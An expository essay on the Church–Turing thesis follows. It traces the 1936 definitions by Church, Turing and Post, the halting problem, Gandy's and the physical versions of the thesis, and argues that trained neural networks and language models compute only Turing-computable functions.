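# Effective calculability, the Church–Turing thesis and what AI systems can compute

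## Effective methods and the definitions of Church, Turing and Post

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute every function that a person could calculate with paper and pencil by following exact instructions, without ingenuity. The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the claim independently in the mid-1930s. Emil Post, a logician in New York, published a third version in 1936. Their papers founded computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems can be solved by a general method.

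Writers have since stretched the thesis to cover physics, the human mind and neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of being given rules by a programmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls some of the claims that now go under the name "at best very distant relatives" of the original, so the original needs to be stated precisely.

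### Effective methods

The thesis concerns effective methods. "Effective" is a term of art here, and logicians use "mechanical" and "systematic" as synonyms for it. A method for reaching some result is effective if it meets four conditions:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each expressible in finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result after finitely many steps.
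3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The truth-table test from elementary logic meets all four conditions. It determines whether a formula that combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", such as "p or not p", is a tautology, meaning that it is true whether its parts are true or false. Without needing any insight, a clerk can list every combination of true and false for the simple statements, one per row, and work out the value of the whole formula on each row, from the innermost brackets outwards. The formula is a tautology if it is true on every row, and otherwise it is not. A formula with n simple statements needs 2ⁿ rows, so thirty statements need more than a billion, which is more than a clerk could finish in practice. The method is still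 effective, because the third condition includes the words "in principle" and none of the conditions limits time or paper.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and many thousands of people in business, government and research had that job. When Turing wrote about what the computer observes on the page and what "state of mind" he is in, he was describing a clerk at a desk. The thesis is about what such a person can do by rote.

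Logicians usually talk about functions instead of methods. For example, let T be the function whose value is 1 for every tautology and 0 for every other formula. An effective method for recognising tautologies is then an effective method for obtaining the values of T. Any family of yes-or-no questions can be turned into a function in this way.

The fourth condition, "no ingenuity", is clear enough for recognising a method when someone produces one. But it isn't a mathematical statement, so nobody can prove a theorem about all the methods that satisfy it. This hardly mattered until the late 1920s.

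### The problem that needed a definition

The notion of an effective method became important because of the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", which the German mathematician David Hilbert and his assistant Wilhelm Ackermann called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. The problem was to find an effective method that determines, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to the "and", "or" and "not" of truth tables, which is enough to state the axioms and theorems of much of mathematics. Hilbert and Ackermann stated the problem in terms of validity, meaning whether the formula is true under every interpretation. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, pointed out that the two versions are equivalent, because Kurt Gödel had proved that the valid formulas and the provable ones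 are the same.

A decision method would settle mechanically whether any given conjecture follows from a finite list of axioms, because a statement follows from such a list exactly when the formula "if the axioms, then the statement" is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* reports that Heinrich Behmann, who worked with Hilbert, compared the hoped-for method to the philosophers' stone and imagined handing the proving of theorems over to labourers. It also reports that G. H. Hardy, in Cambridge, expected that no such method existed and was glad of it, since with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Logicians did find methods for some classes of formulas. Leopold Löwenheim handled those that contain only one-place predicates ("x is even", but not "x is less than y"), and several others handled those with restricted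 patterns of "every" and "some".

John von Neumann suspected that the full problem had no solution, but admitted that he did not know how anyone would prove it. A positive answer requires only a method that others can inspect and agree is effective, whereas a negative answer has to exclude every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and so requires an exact description of the whole class. *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens* (De Mol, 2013) gives this as the reason Church and Turing needed formal definitions.

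### Three definitions

Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, offered two definitions of effective calculability and proved them equivalent. One uses the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that he and his students had developed. A formula λx[M] stands for a function of x, and applying that function to N means replacing x with N in M. Formulas also represent numbers. The number 2 is λab.a(a(b)), which applies a twice to b, and 3 is λab.a(a(a(b))). The formula λnab.a(n(a)(b)) adds one to a number n. Applying it to the formula for 2 and carrying out the substitutions adds a third a, which gives the formula for 3. A function of positive integers is λ-definable if some formula turns the numeral for each input into the numeral for the correct output through such substitutions.

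Church's other definition uses equations. Write S(x) for the number after x, and consider these two lines:

f(x, 1) = S(x)
f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y))

These equations define addition. To find f(2, 2), we rewrite the second 2 as S(1). The second equation gives S(f(2, 1)), the first turns f(2, 1) into 3, and the answer is S(3), or 4. The calculation uses only two operations, substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Under the definition Church adapted from Gödel and Jacques Herbrand, a function is recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which these operations derive exactly one value for every input.

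*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives a definition that looks much more like a clerk at work than either of these two, though both are precise. Turing started from a person who computes with pencil and paper and stripped away whatever seemed inessential. This left a device with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. The device scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state it enters next. In modern notation, the machine is a finite table, a function δ that takes a pair (state, symbol) to a triple (new symbol, move, new state).

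Here is a complete machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts on the rightmost digit, in a state called "carry".

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stays | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | stays | halt |

If the machine starts with 1011 (eleven) on the tape, it first reads the final 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010. At the second step it does the same to the next 1, leaving 1000. At the third it reads 0, writes 1 and halts, leaving 1100 (twelve). The machine uses the third line of the table for a number like 111, where the carry runs past the left-hand end and requires a new digit.

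These three lines work for a binary number of any length. The table stays the same size, but a number with a million digits takes up a million squares of tape. Turing's definition allows as much tape as the calculation needs and puts no limit on the number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that these two idealisations ensure that no function fails to count as computable just because memory or time runs out. They also mean that some Turing-computable functions can't be computed in practice, because they would need more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe.

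Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, described nearly the same thing without a machine. His paper is three pages long. A worker moves along an endless row of boxes, each of which is empty or has a single stroke in it. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, step to the right, step to the left, and determine whether the present box has a mark. Beyond that the worker only follows a numbered list of directions. Each direction has one of three forms: perform an act and go to direction j; check the box and go to direction j or direction k according to the result; stop. If n strokes to the right of the starting point represent the number n, then adding one takes four directions:

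1. Step right, then go to direction 2.
2. If the box has a mark, go to direction 1; if not, go to direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then go to direction 4.
4. Stop.

Post knew Church's paper but had not seen Turing's when he wrote this. He included an instruction to stop, unlike Turing, whose machines print the digits of a number for ever. Halting in textbook Turing machines, including the one above, comes from Post.

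### One class of functions, one machine for all of them

The definitions pick out the same functions, though they look very different. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions are exactly the recursive ones. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper for publication, and he added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition is equivalent to λ-definability. To show that a machine can compute every λ-definable function, he outlined one that takes a λ-formula, works through everything obtainable from it by substitution, and stops searching when it reaches a formula for a number. For the converse, he coded each momentary state of a machine, including its tape, as a single integer and argued that the step from one integer to the next is λ-definable. Post expected his own formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness, and it is. "Computable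 function" can therefore be defined in any of these ways. The usual definition is Turing's, which requires that some machine output the function's value for every input.

The formal definitions pick out the same class of functions. Their equivalence does not imply that procedures written in different notations are equally fast or resemble each other. It also does not prove that the definitions match the informal notion of an effective method, though Church thought it strengthened the case. Turing argued for that match mainly by analyzing what a human computer can take in and alter at one moment.

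Turing's paper contains a second idea, at least as important as the first: a machine's table is a finite piece of text, so it can be written on a tape. He replaced the state numbered i by the letter D followed by i copies of A, and the symbol numbered j by D followed by j copies of C. In this code, with 0 as symbol 1 and 1 as symbol 2, the first line of the increment table becomes DADCCDCLDA. Replacing letters by digits makes it 3132232431. Every machine thus has a number, and Turing printed the 47-digit number of a simple machine that prints 0101... without end.

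Turing then wrote out the table for a universal machine, which takes a description of another machine as input and reproduces that machine's behaviour. Its tape holds a record of the other machine's current tape, state and position. At each step, it searches the description for the instruction that matches the current state and scanned symbol, then follows that instruction to write the next complete record. These steps are ordinary rule-following, so a finite table is enough to specify them. One fixed machine can therefore compute every computable function, given the right input. This is the logical basis of the stored-program computer. It also means that programs are data, so one program can take another program, or itself, as input.

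### Post's objection

Church "defined" effective calculability by identifying it with recursiveness, and he wrote that this definition had as much justification as a formal definition of an intuitive notion can ever have. Post objected in the last footnote of his paper that presenting the identification as a definition conceals a discovery about the limits of human mathematical power and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He preferred to call it a working hypothesis, and he hoped that further work would establish it as a natural law.

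Post had been in Church's position himself. De Mol recounts how, as a young researcher at Princeton in 1920–21, he set out to find a single decision method for all of mathematics and became convinced that none exists. He had reduced very elaborate logical systems to a primitive kind of string-rewriting. Assuming that everything anyone can generate by rule can be generated in that form, he concluded that some problems cannot be solved by any means. He did not publish. His confidence in the assumption came from months of working with the systems, and he saw that readers without that experience would not share it. He wanted an analysis of all the ways in which the human mind can set up finite processes, and the worker and the boxes most probably came from that effort.

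Post's complaint is only partly fair to Church, who did not pretend that the intuitive notion was already exact and who gave arguments for the match. But Post was right about the logic. If "effectively calculable" means "recursive", then no discovery could count against the statement that every effectively calculable function is recursive. If the statement is a hypothesis, it could be refuted by a single function that people can calculate by rote and no Turing machine can compute. The difference has no practical effect when the thesis is applied only to people calculating by hand. It matters a good deal when the thesis is applied to a device that Church never considered, such as a trained neural network, because a definition settles by stipulation a question that a hypothesis leaves open.

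It matters for impossibility proofs too, and the most famous of these shows where.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops when run on that input. It is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the standard proof, which is short.

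Suppose some program H decides halting. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes, returning "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it doesn't. We can then write a program q that uses H. Given the text of a program p, q runs H to check whether p halts on its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q halts.

If q halts when given its own text as input, then H must have returned "yes", but then q loops for ever. If q does not halt, then H must have returned "no", but then q halts. Both cases are contradictory. Every part of q except H is routine to construct, so H cannot exist.

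Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after the diagonal of a table that lists every program down the side and the text of every program along the top, in the same order. Each cell contains "halts" or "runs on", so the diagonal shows what each program does when given its own text. The program q does the opposite of every diagonal entry, so it differs from each row in at least one place. This contradicts the assumption that the table lists every program.

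Nearly every textbook credits the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur there. Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This problem and the halting problem are easily converted into each other. If a program is altered to print a special symbol just before it halts, a test for printing that symbol becomes a test for halting, and the reverse alteration is just as easy. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that a qualified attribution to Turing is reasonable, which seems right.

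Turing then used the printing problem to show that the *Entscheidungsproblem* is unsolvable. For each machine, he showed how to write a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether a machine ever prints 0, which no machine can do. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier using the λ-calculus. He proved that no recursive function determines whether a given formula has a normal form, a form in which no further substitutions are possible.

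These results are theorems about Turing machines and recursive functions, and their proofs do not depend on the thesis. But Hilbert had asked for an effective method. If there were such a method, then by the thesis a Turing machine could do the same job, and the theorems show that no such machine exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* outlines Church's proof and identifies the step from "effectively calculable" to "λ-definable", which rests on the thesis alone. Post had this step in mind when he wrote that only a natural law could turn Church's theorem into a conclusion about all methods of solvability.

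### Families of questions, and answers that only come out one way

Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, though people often misapply it to single hard ones. Consider a program that tries all positive whole numbers x, y and z, and all exponents n above 2, in some systematic order, and halts if it finds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. While Fermat's Last Theorem was open, nobody knew whether this program halts. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it doesn't. The question was extremely hard, but it was never undecidable in this sense, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gave the correct answer even before anyone knew which. Any finite collection of such questions is also decidable, since some finite table lists the right answers, even if no one can write it out. Church used Fermat's equation to illustrate what it means to ask for an effectively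 calculable function, and he remarked that the problem becomes trivial without that requirement.

So the halting theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not identify any program whose behaviour must remain unknown. Turing described an uncomputable sequence whose nth digit records whether n is the number of a machine that goes on printing digits for ever. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, any given number of its digits might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process", and that after a certain point an essentially new method would be needed to get more. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, by contrast, exhibits particular statements that a particular system of axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

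Undecidable problems also differ from one another. In the halting problem, every "yes" can be confirmed by running the program until it halts, but there is no general way to confirm a "no". A program that has run for a year may still stop in the next second. Some "no" answers are easy to confirm because, as Hamkins and Nenu note, a run that returns to exactly the same state and tape contents is in a loop and will repeat for ever. The hard cases are runs that never stop and never repeat, such as the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

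Provability in first-order logic has the same asymmetry. Turing described a machine that lists all the provable formulas one after another, so every provable formula eventually appears. A formula that has not yet appeared may be unprovable or may have a long proof. A recursive process can likewise list Church's formulas that have a normal form, but no recursive process can decide, for every formula, whether it has one.

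A yes-or-no problem is decidable exactly when one procedure eventually confirms every "yes" answer and another eventually confirms every "no". Alternating steps of the two procedures then decides the problem, because one of them must finish. Running a machine until it halts confirms every "yes" answer to the halting problem, but the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can confirm every "no". Turing's question of whether a machine will go on printing digits forever is strictly harder than the halting problem, and neither its "yes" answers nor its "no" answers have a general method of confirmation. A machine that has printed a million digits may never print another, and one that has printed nothing for years may start again.

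## Why the thesis is accepted, and whether a neural network falls under it

The conclusion that no method solves the decision problem depends on the thesis. Since nobody can inspect every method that a person could follow, support for it has to be indirect. Most of it comes from Turing's study of what people do when they calculate, and from the agreement between very different definitions of calculability. Some logicians have also tried to prove the thesis.

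All of this evidence is about people working by rote. A neural network is not a person, and it isn't obvious that a network follows rules at all, so we need a separate argument to establish whether the evidence applies to networks.

### What a human calculator can take in

Turing began with the limitations of a clerk. A clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, because in an infinite stock some would look almost exactly alike. A clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once, at most B. Turing pointed out that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. To look at other squares, the clerk can shift attention by at most a fixed distance, L. In one elementary operation, the clerk changes at most one symbol, which must be in view. What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state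 of mind". Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because some of an infinite number would be too similar to tell apart.

A machine can have the same limits if it scans up to B squares at once, moves up to L squares at a time, and has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine scans one square and moves one square at a time, but it can do the same work more slowly. It reads the B squares one after another, keeps track of their contents with its internal states, and replaces each long move with several short ones. So if Turing described the clerk correctly, a Turing machine can do whatever the clerk can do.

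The states of mind look like the weak point, since a human thought seems much richer than a setting of levers. Turing replied that written notes could replace them. The clerk could get up from the desk after every step, leaving a note that explains how to carry out one step and write the next note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reply that doesn't need the notes. Suppose that the clerk sees five squares at a time and uses ten digits and a blank. Then the clerk can see 11⁵, or 161,051, different arrangements of symbols. However rich a state of mind may be, a table with 161,051 rows describes everything it contributes to the calculation, because each row lists what the clerk does on seeing one arrangement. Finitely many states give finitely many tables, and all of them fit on a tape.

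This analysis persuaded Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". But he later objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) reports Kleene's answer that people must be able to describe an algorithm to one another completely before they use it. Nobody can do that, in a finite conversation, for a method that depends on states of mind no one has yet had. This seems a good answer, but it covers only methods laid down in advance. It doesn't apply to a mathematician looking for a new proof, who isn't following such a method.

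Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, had a smaller complaint, that Turing passed "much too briefly" from a sheet of paper to a tape, since squares that touch on a page may lie far apart on a tape. For a page of sums, this probably only slows the machine, which can move from one square to the other. But people also calculate with diagrams, trees and tables, and Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, ask how anyone can be certain that a string of symbols can replace every such structure.

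### The agreement of definitions

Textbooks usually rely instead on Church's argument that independent attempts to define calculability keep arriving at the same functions. The definitions of 1936 agree on these functions, and the register machines, Markov string-rewriting algorithms and general-purpose programming languages developed since then all compute the same ones.

The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out "a systematic error" here. If one of several equivalent definitions is wrong, they all are, and an earlier candidate did turn out to be wrong. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable by a program that fixes the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. For some time these seemed to be all the calculable functions. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rote but that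 no such program can compute. Even if someone had invented five more definitions of the primitive recursive functions in the meantime, their agreement would not have shown that these were all the calculable functions.

Nobody has found a function that is effectively calculable but not Turing computable, in the way that Ackermann's function is calculable but not primitive recursive. Dershowitz and Gurevich give this little weight, since Newtonian mechanics survived for far longer before it failed. The comparison is a little unfair, because physicists needed new instruments to find where Newton went wrong, whereas a counterexample to the thesis would need only pencil, paper and an idea, and logicians have known what to look for since 1936. Still, the inventors of all these definitions had the same informal notion in mind and could have shared a blind spot. Turing's analysis is the better reply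 to Kreisel because it starts from how a clerk calculates and only then arrives at a notation.

### Attempts at proof

Turing did not think his thesis could be proved mathematically. He described every possible argument for it as an appeal to intuition, and wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". Many logicians have agreed because "effective" is an informal word, but Elliott Mendelson showed that this reason is too weak. Everyone accepts the converse of the thesis, that every Turing-computable function is effectively calculable, because a clerk can follow the machine's table by rote. That argument is about as clear as a proof can be, although it involves the same informal word.

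Saul Kripke offered a proof of the thesis in 2013 that treats calculation as a kind of deduction. For example, if a program puts 2 in a storage location r and then adds 3 to whatever r contains, it follows logically that r ends up containing 5. Kripke then assumed that first-order logic can express every step of any mathematical argument, a claim known as Hilbert's thesis. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows logically from premises in first-order logic also has a formal proof, and Turing had shown that a machine can find every formal proof. So a machine can reach the result of any calculation.

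Kripke's argument assumes Hilbert's thesis, and every later step is a theorem, so the argument depends entirely on that assumption. Michael Rabin objected that the argument is circular. Someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can also suppose that there is a stronger logic, whose proofs people could check by an effective procedure that no Turing machine can carry out. Kripke's argument rules this out only by assuming that first-order logic is enough.

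Dershowitz and Gurevich proceed from four postulates about algorithms:

1. An algorithm passes through a sequence of separate states, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them. Only the structure matters, and the choice of objects makes no difference.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step involves exploring an unlimited part of the state.
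4. Only operations that are undeniably computable are available at the start.

They prove that if such an algorithm starts from basic arithmetic, any function on whole numbers that it computes is recursive. A state may be a graph, a matrix or a geometrical drawing, so their proof does not start by encoding everything on a tape. This answers much of the worry about data structures. The postulate about the initial state excludes algorithms that start with abilities no clerk has, such as infinitely precise arithmetic on real numbers.

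Boker and Dershowitz report the natural criticism that the proof only shifts the problem to its postulates. A reader who accepts the postulates must accept the conclusion, but the claim that they cover every effective method is itself unproved, because it concerns an informal notion. Defenders answer that every proof has to start from some axioms. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), writing in *Communications of the ACM*, side with Turing. They consider the arguments more than sufficient to establish the thesis, but not a mathematical proof. This seems right, though the postulates make a sceptic's job harder. Anyone who wants to deny the thesis now has to describe a calculation that can be done by hand and identify the postulate it breaks.

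### From clerks to machines

These arguments rely on facts about people. Turing could assume that only one symbol changes at a time because a person writes one symbol at a time, but a machine may print any number at once. The standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, all the cells update together according to the states of their neighbours. The grid can be any size, so there is no fixed limit on how many cells can change at once.

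In 1980 Gandy therefore separated Turing's thesis from what he called Thesis M, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a machine can calculate. Without restrictions Thesis M is false, at least on paper. Newton's laws allow rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and Gandy pointed out that machines built from these could escape it. He also set aside analogue machines, which work with continuously varying quantities. That left discrete machines, which move in separate steps, and among those the deterministic ones. As Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak describe it, his case rests on two physical assumptions, that components can't be smaller than some minimum size and that effects can't travel faster than some maximum speed. He turned these into four principles, roughly as follows:

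1. A finite arrangement of parts describes each state of the machine, and a fixed rule leads from each state to the next.
2. Parts may contain smaller parts, but only down to a fixed depth.
3. A finite stock of types of basic part is enough to assemble every state.
4. What happens next in any region depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device obeying these principles can. This covers the Game of Life and much parallel computing. He also claimed that every discrete deterministic machine obeys the principles, but that claim is not a theorem, and critics have found gaps in it. The principles do not cover machines whose parts run out of step with one another. They also do not cover quantum systems as they stand, although Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek have extended the proof to quantum systems under further assumptions.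 Critics also point to hypothetical machines that would use general relativity to fit an endless calculation into a finite time.

Claims about physics go further still. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three by strength, taking the names "modest" and "bold" from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and adding a "super-bold" version of their own.

| Claim | What a Turing machine can supposedly do | Standing |
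|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | compute whatever a person can calculate by rote | almost universally accepted |
| Gandy's thesis | compute whatever a discrete deterministic machine can | proved for machines that obey his principles |
| Modest physical thesis | compute every function that a physical computing system computes | open |
| Bold physical thesis | simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | open |
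| Super-bold physical thesis | calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour | open |

The halting problem shows how the bold and super-bold claims differ. A Turing machine can simulate another machine for any number of steps, but it can't in general determine whether that machine will ever stop. In 2015, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved a similar result in quantum physics. No algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain class of idealised models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This result threatens the super-bold claim if real materials resemble the models, which is not known. It does not threaten the bold claim, because a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each physical process in the models.

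In a 1981 paper, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions and develops in an uncomputable way. If such a wave could exist, the bold thesis would be false, but the modest thesis could still be true, because a wave spreading through space is presumably not computing anything.

### Did Church and Turing mean machines?

The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued since the 1990s that writers constantly confuse these claims. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used the name "Church's thesis" for the claim that there is a most general kind of machine. The philosopher John Searle used Church's thesis to conclude that a digital computer can simulate the brain. In Copeland's view, both treated the strong support for a claim about clerks as support for a much less secure claim about machines or brains. The agreement of definitions doesn't support the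 claims about machines or brains, because Church, Turing and Post were all defining what a person can calculate. *Effective Computation by Human and Machine* describes this reading of the 1936 papers as the dominant one.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, rejects the view that the thesis concerns only human calculation. Turing opens his paper by calling a number computable "if its decimal can be written down by a machine", and in a 1947 lecture he described "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes as synonymous. Müller argues that Turing cared whether the process was mechanical, not who or what carried it out. He also accuses Copeland of attacking a straw man, the claim that people can in principle calculate every function that any machine can generate. Imaginary analogue devices easily refute that claim, but they are not counterexamples to the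 traditional thesis, which covers only algorithms, and algorithms proceed in discrete steps.

*Turing* (2002), in the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, cites Church in this dispute. His 1937 review described Turing's criterion in terms of any computing machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. The review treated the clerk with pencil and paper as a particular case of such a machine. Church also told Post that computability "by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness" seemed an adequate account of effectiveness.

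Copeland replies that Turing explained in the same 1947 lecture that by "machine process" he meant one that his own type of machine could carry out. On that reading, Turing's remark about synonyms restates the thesis about rules of thumb. The evidence about Church is harder to dismiss. But what either man meant matters less than what their arguments support, and Turing's argument supports only the claim about people, so Gandy had to write a new one for machines. The two camps also disagree less than it seems, since both accept that Turing machines can compute whatever follows from an explicit list of discrete steps. They disagree about analogue and exotic hardware.

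### A neural network on paper

A neural network follows symbolic steps, so the Church–Turing thesis applies to it, even though it does not look like an explicit list of steps. In an old-fashioned spam filter, a programmer can point to the rule that blocked a message. A trained network contains only numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs are right. Usually no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person would recognise.

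The way to test this is to run one by hand. A typical artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Computers store each of these numbers at a fixed precision, meaning with a set number of bits, and round whatever doesn't fit. Our clerk will round to two decimal places after each multiplication. Here is a network of two neurons, in which A feeds B:

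- Neuron A: 0.75 × (first input) − 0.31 × (second input) + 0.12
- Neuron B: 1.6 × (output of A) − 0.20

Suppose that the inputs are 0.6 and 0.9. The clerk proceeds like this:

1. 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.
2. 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.279, which rounds to 0.28.
3. 0.45 − 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.29. This is positive, so A outputs 0.29.
4. 1.6 × 0.29 = 0.464, which rounds to 0.46.
5. 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26. This is positive, so B outputs 0.26.

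If the first input is 0.2 instead, A's total is 0.15 − 0.28 + 0.12 = −0.01, so A outputs zero. B's total is then −0.20, so B also outputs zero.

Without rounding, the first calculation gives 0.2656, which is closer to 0.27 than to 0.26, so the rounding is part of the rule. To match a real computer digit for digit, a clerk must copy its rounding and the order of its additions, because with rounding a different order can give a slightly different sum. Given those details, every step is ordinary arithmetic on digits, which are symbols. The rules for this arithmetic are readable even though the network has no readable rules about spam.

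A large language model differs from this network mainly in size. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token is called a "forward pass". Besides multiplications and additions, a forward pass includes some divisions, square roots and exponentials, which at fixed precision can be done by more arithmetic or by looking up entries in a finite table. Suppose the model has 10¹¹ parameters (weights and biases) and uses all of them for every token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A clerk doing one operation every ten seconds would need 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years working without a break, not counting the extra work of relating the token to the text before it. In 1947 Turing expected his planned electronic computer, the ACE, to do the work of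 about 10,000 human computers. That many clerks, if they could share the job evenly, would take a little over six years to produce a token.

None of this stops the method from being effective, because 2 × 10¹¹ is still a finite number of steps, just as the billion rows of a truth table were finite.

The example also makes the dispute about machines less pressing. The forward pass of a network on a digital computer falls under the thesis even on Copeland's narrow reading, because a clerk could carry it out. We hardly need the thesis here, since the network already runs as a program, and turning a program for fixed-precision arithmetic into a Turing machine is routine. Theorems about Turing machines therefore apply to the network directly.

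### Training, chance and analogue chips

Training uses the same kind of arithmetic. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats this with more examples. The calculus step is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens of text, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the clerk about 2 × 10¹⁸ years.

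Training also uses random numbers, usually to set the initial weights and to order the examples. A program normally calculates these numbers from a starting number, the seed, so a clerk who has the seed, the data and the exact order of operations will arrive at the same weights as the computer. The clerk must be given the data, because no rule generates what people happened to write on the internet. The effective method is therefore a method for getting from a particular body of text to a particular set of weights.

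Chance also enters when a model generates text. The forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one, often at random. If the random choice is computed from a seed, the clerk can compute it too. If it comes from physical noise, the process doesn't fit the textbook account of algorithms by Hartley Rogers, a student of Church, which excludes "random methods or devices, e.g., dice". The same input can then lead to different outputs, so there is no function from input to output, and the thesis applies only to functions.

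One easy repair is to give the clerk a list of the random digits as an extra input. The other, which Boker and Dershowitz call the prevailing answer, is to say that a computation very likely to give the correct result computes the function whose value is the most likely outcome. When the number of random digits is limited, a clerk can find that outcome by trying every possible list of digits and counting how often each result occurs. Copeland and Shagrir note that an endless sequence of truly random digits is uncomputable, but a supply of unpredictable digits is not a method for answering any particular question.

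Analogue hardware is the hardest case. Some experimental chips store weights as electrical conductances and add currents together in a wire, so no digits appear until someone measures the result. Rogers's account also excludes "continuous methods or analogue devices", and Gandy's principles do not cover them. Whether a Turing machine can match such a chip depends on physics, and the question falls under the modest and bold physical theses. Idealised networks whose weights are real numbers of unlimited precision can in theory exceed Turing machines, but noise limits the precision of the conductances in a real chip. If a chip only does a digital network's arithmetic less accurately, there is no reason to expect it to compute anything a Turing machine cannot. This is a judgment about known devices, and the arguments of 1936 do not guarantee it.

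### "No ingenuity" and no understanding

Another form of the objection concerns the fourth condition on effective methods, that following one requires no insight or ingenuity. Language models write poems and prove theorems, and nobody fully understands how, so their work may not seem rote.

But the condition applies only to carrying out the instructions, not to finding them. Boker and Dershowitz explicitly say that whoever designs a method can be as creative as they like, and only the person executing it has to follow predefined instructions. For example, people can do long division without ingenuity, even though inventing the method required it. Similarly, a training procedure found the neural network's weights, but the clerk would carry out the same steps if an engineer had chosen those weights by hand.

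The person carrying out the method doesn't have to understand it either. In his design for the ACE, Turing described the problems it could solve as a subset of those open to "human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". The clerk with the 10¹¹ parameters wouldn't know what kind of text the finished token belongs to. Perhaps nobody else could explain why the weights produce a good sonnet. This is a serious problem for people who want to predict or correct the model, but it doesn't affect whether the method is effective. The clerk's lack of insight also doesn't show that the output is unoriginal or dull, because the definition of an effective method doesn't cover the quality of the result.

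### Networks that do not compute

In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini seems to disagree with all this. He argues that many neural networks perform computations in the sense of computability theory, some classically and some non-classically, and that others do not compute. He thinks brains may well be in this last group.

Piccinini, however, wants to know what kind of process goes on inside a physical network. If a clerk can work out the network's output by hand, the function from inputs to outputs is computable, but this doesn't establish that the network itself computes. A clerk can also calculate where a planet will be next year without the planet calculating anything.

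At the hardware level, today's language models compute classically. They are programs running on ordinary digital computers, which Piccinini counts among the networks that compute classically because they are very large networks of logic gates. Explaining something by a neural network also does not rule out explaining it by computation, and *The Resilience of Computationalism* dismisses the supposed conflict as a red herring.

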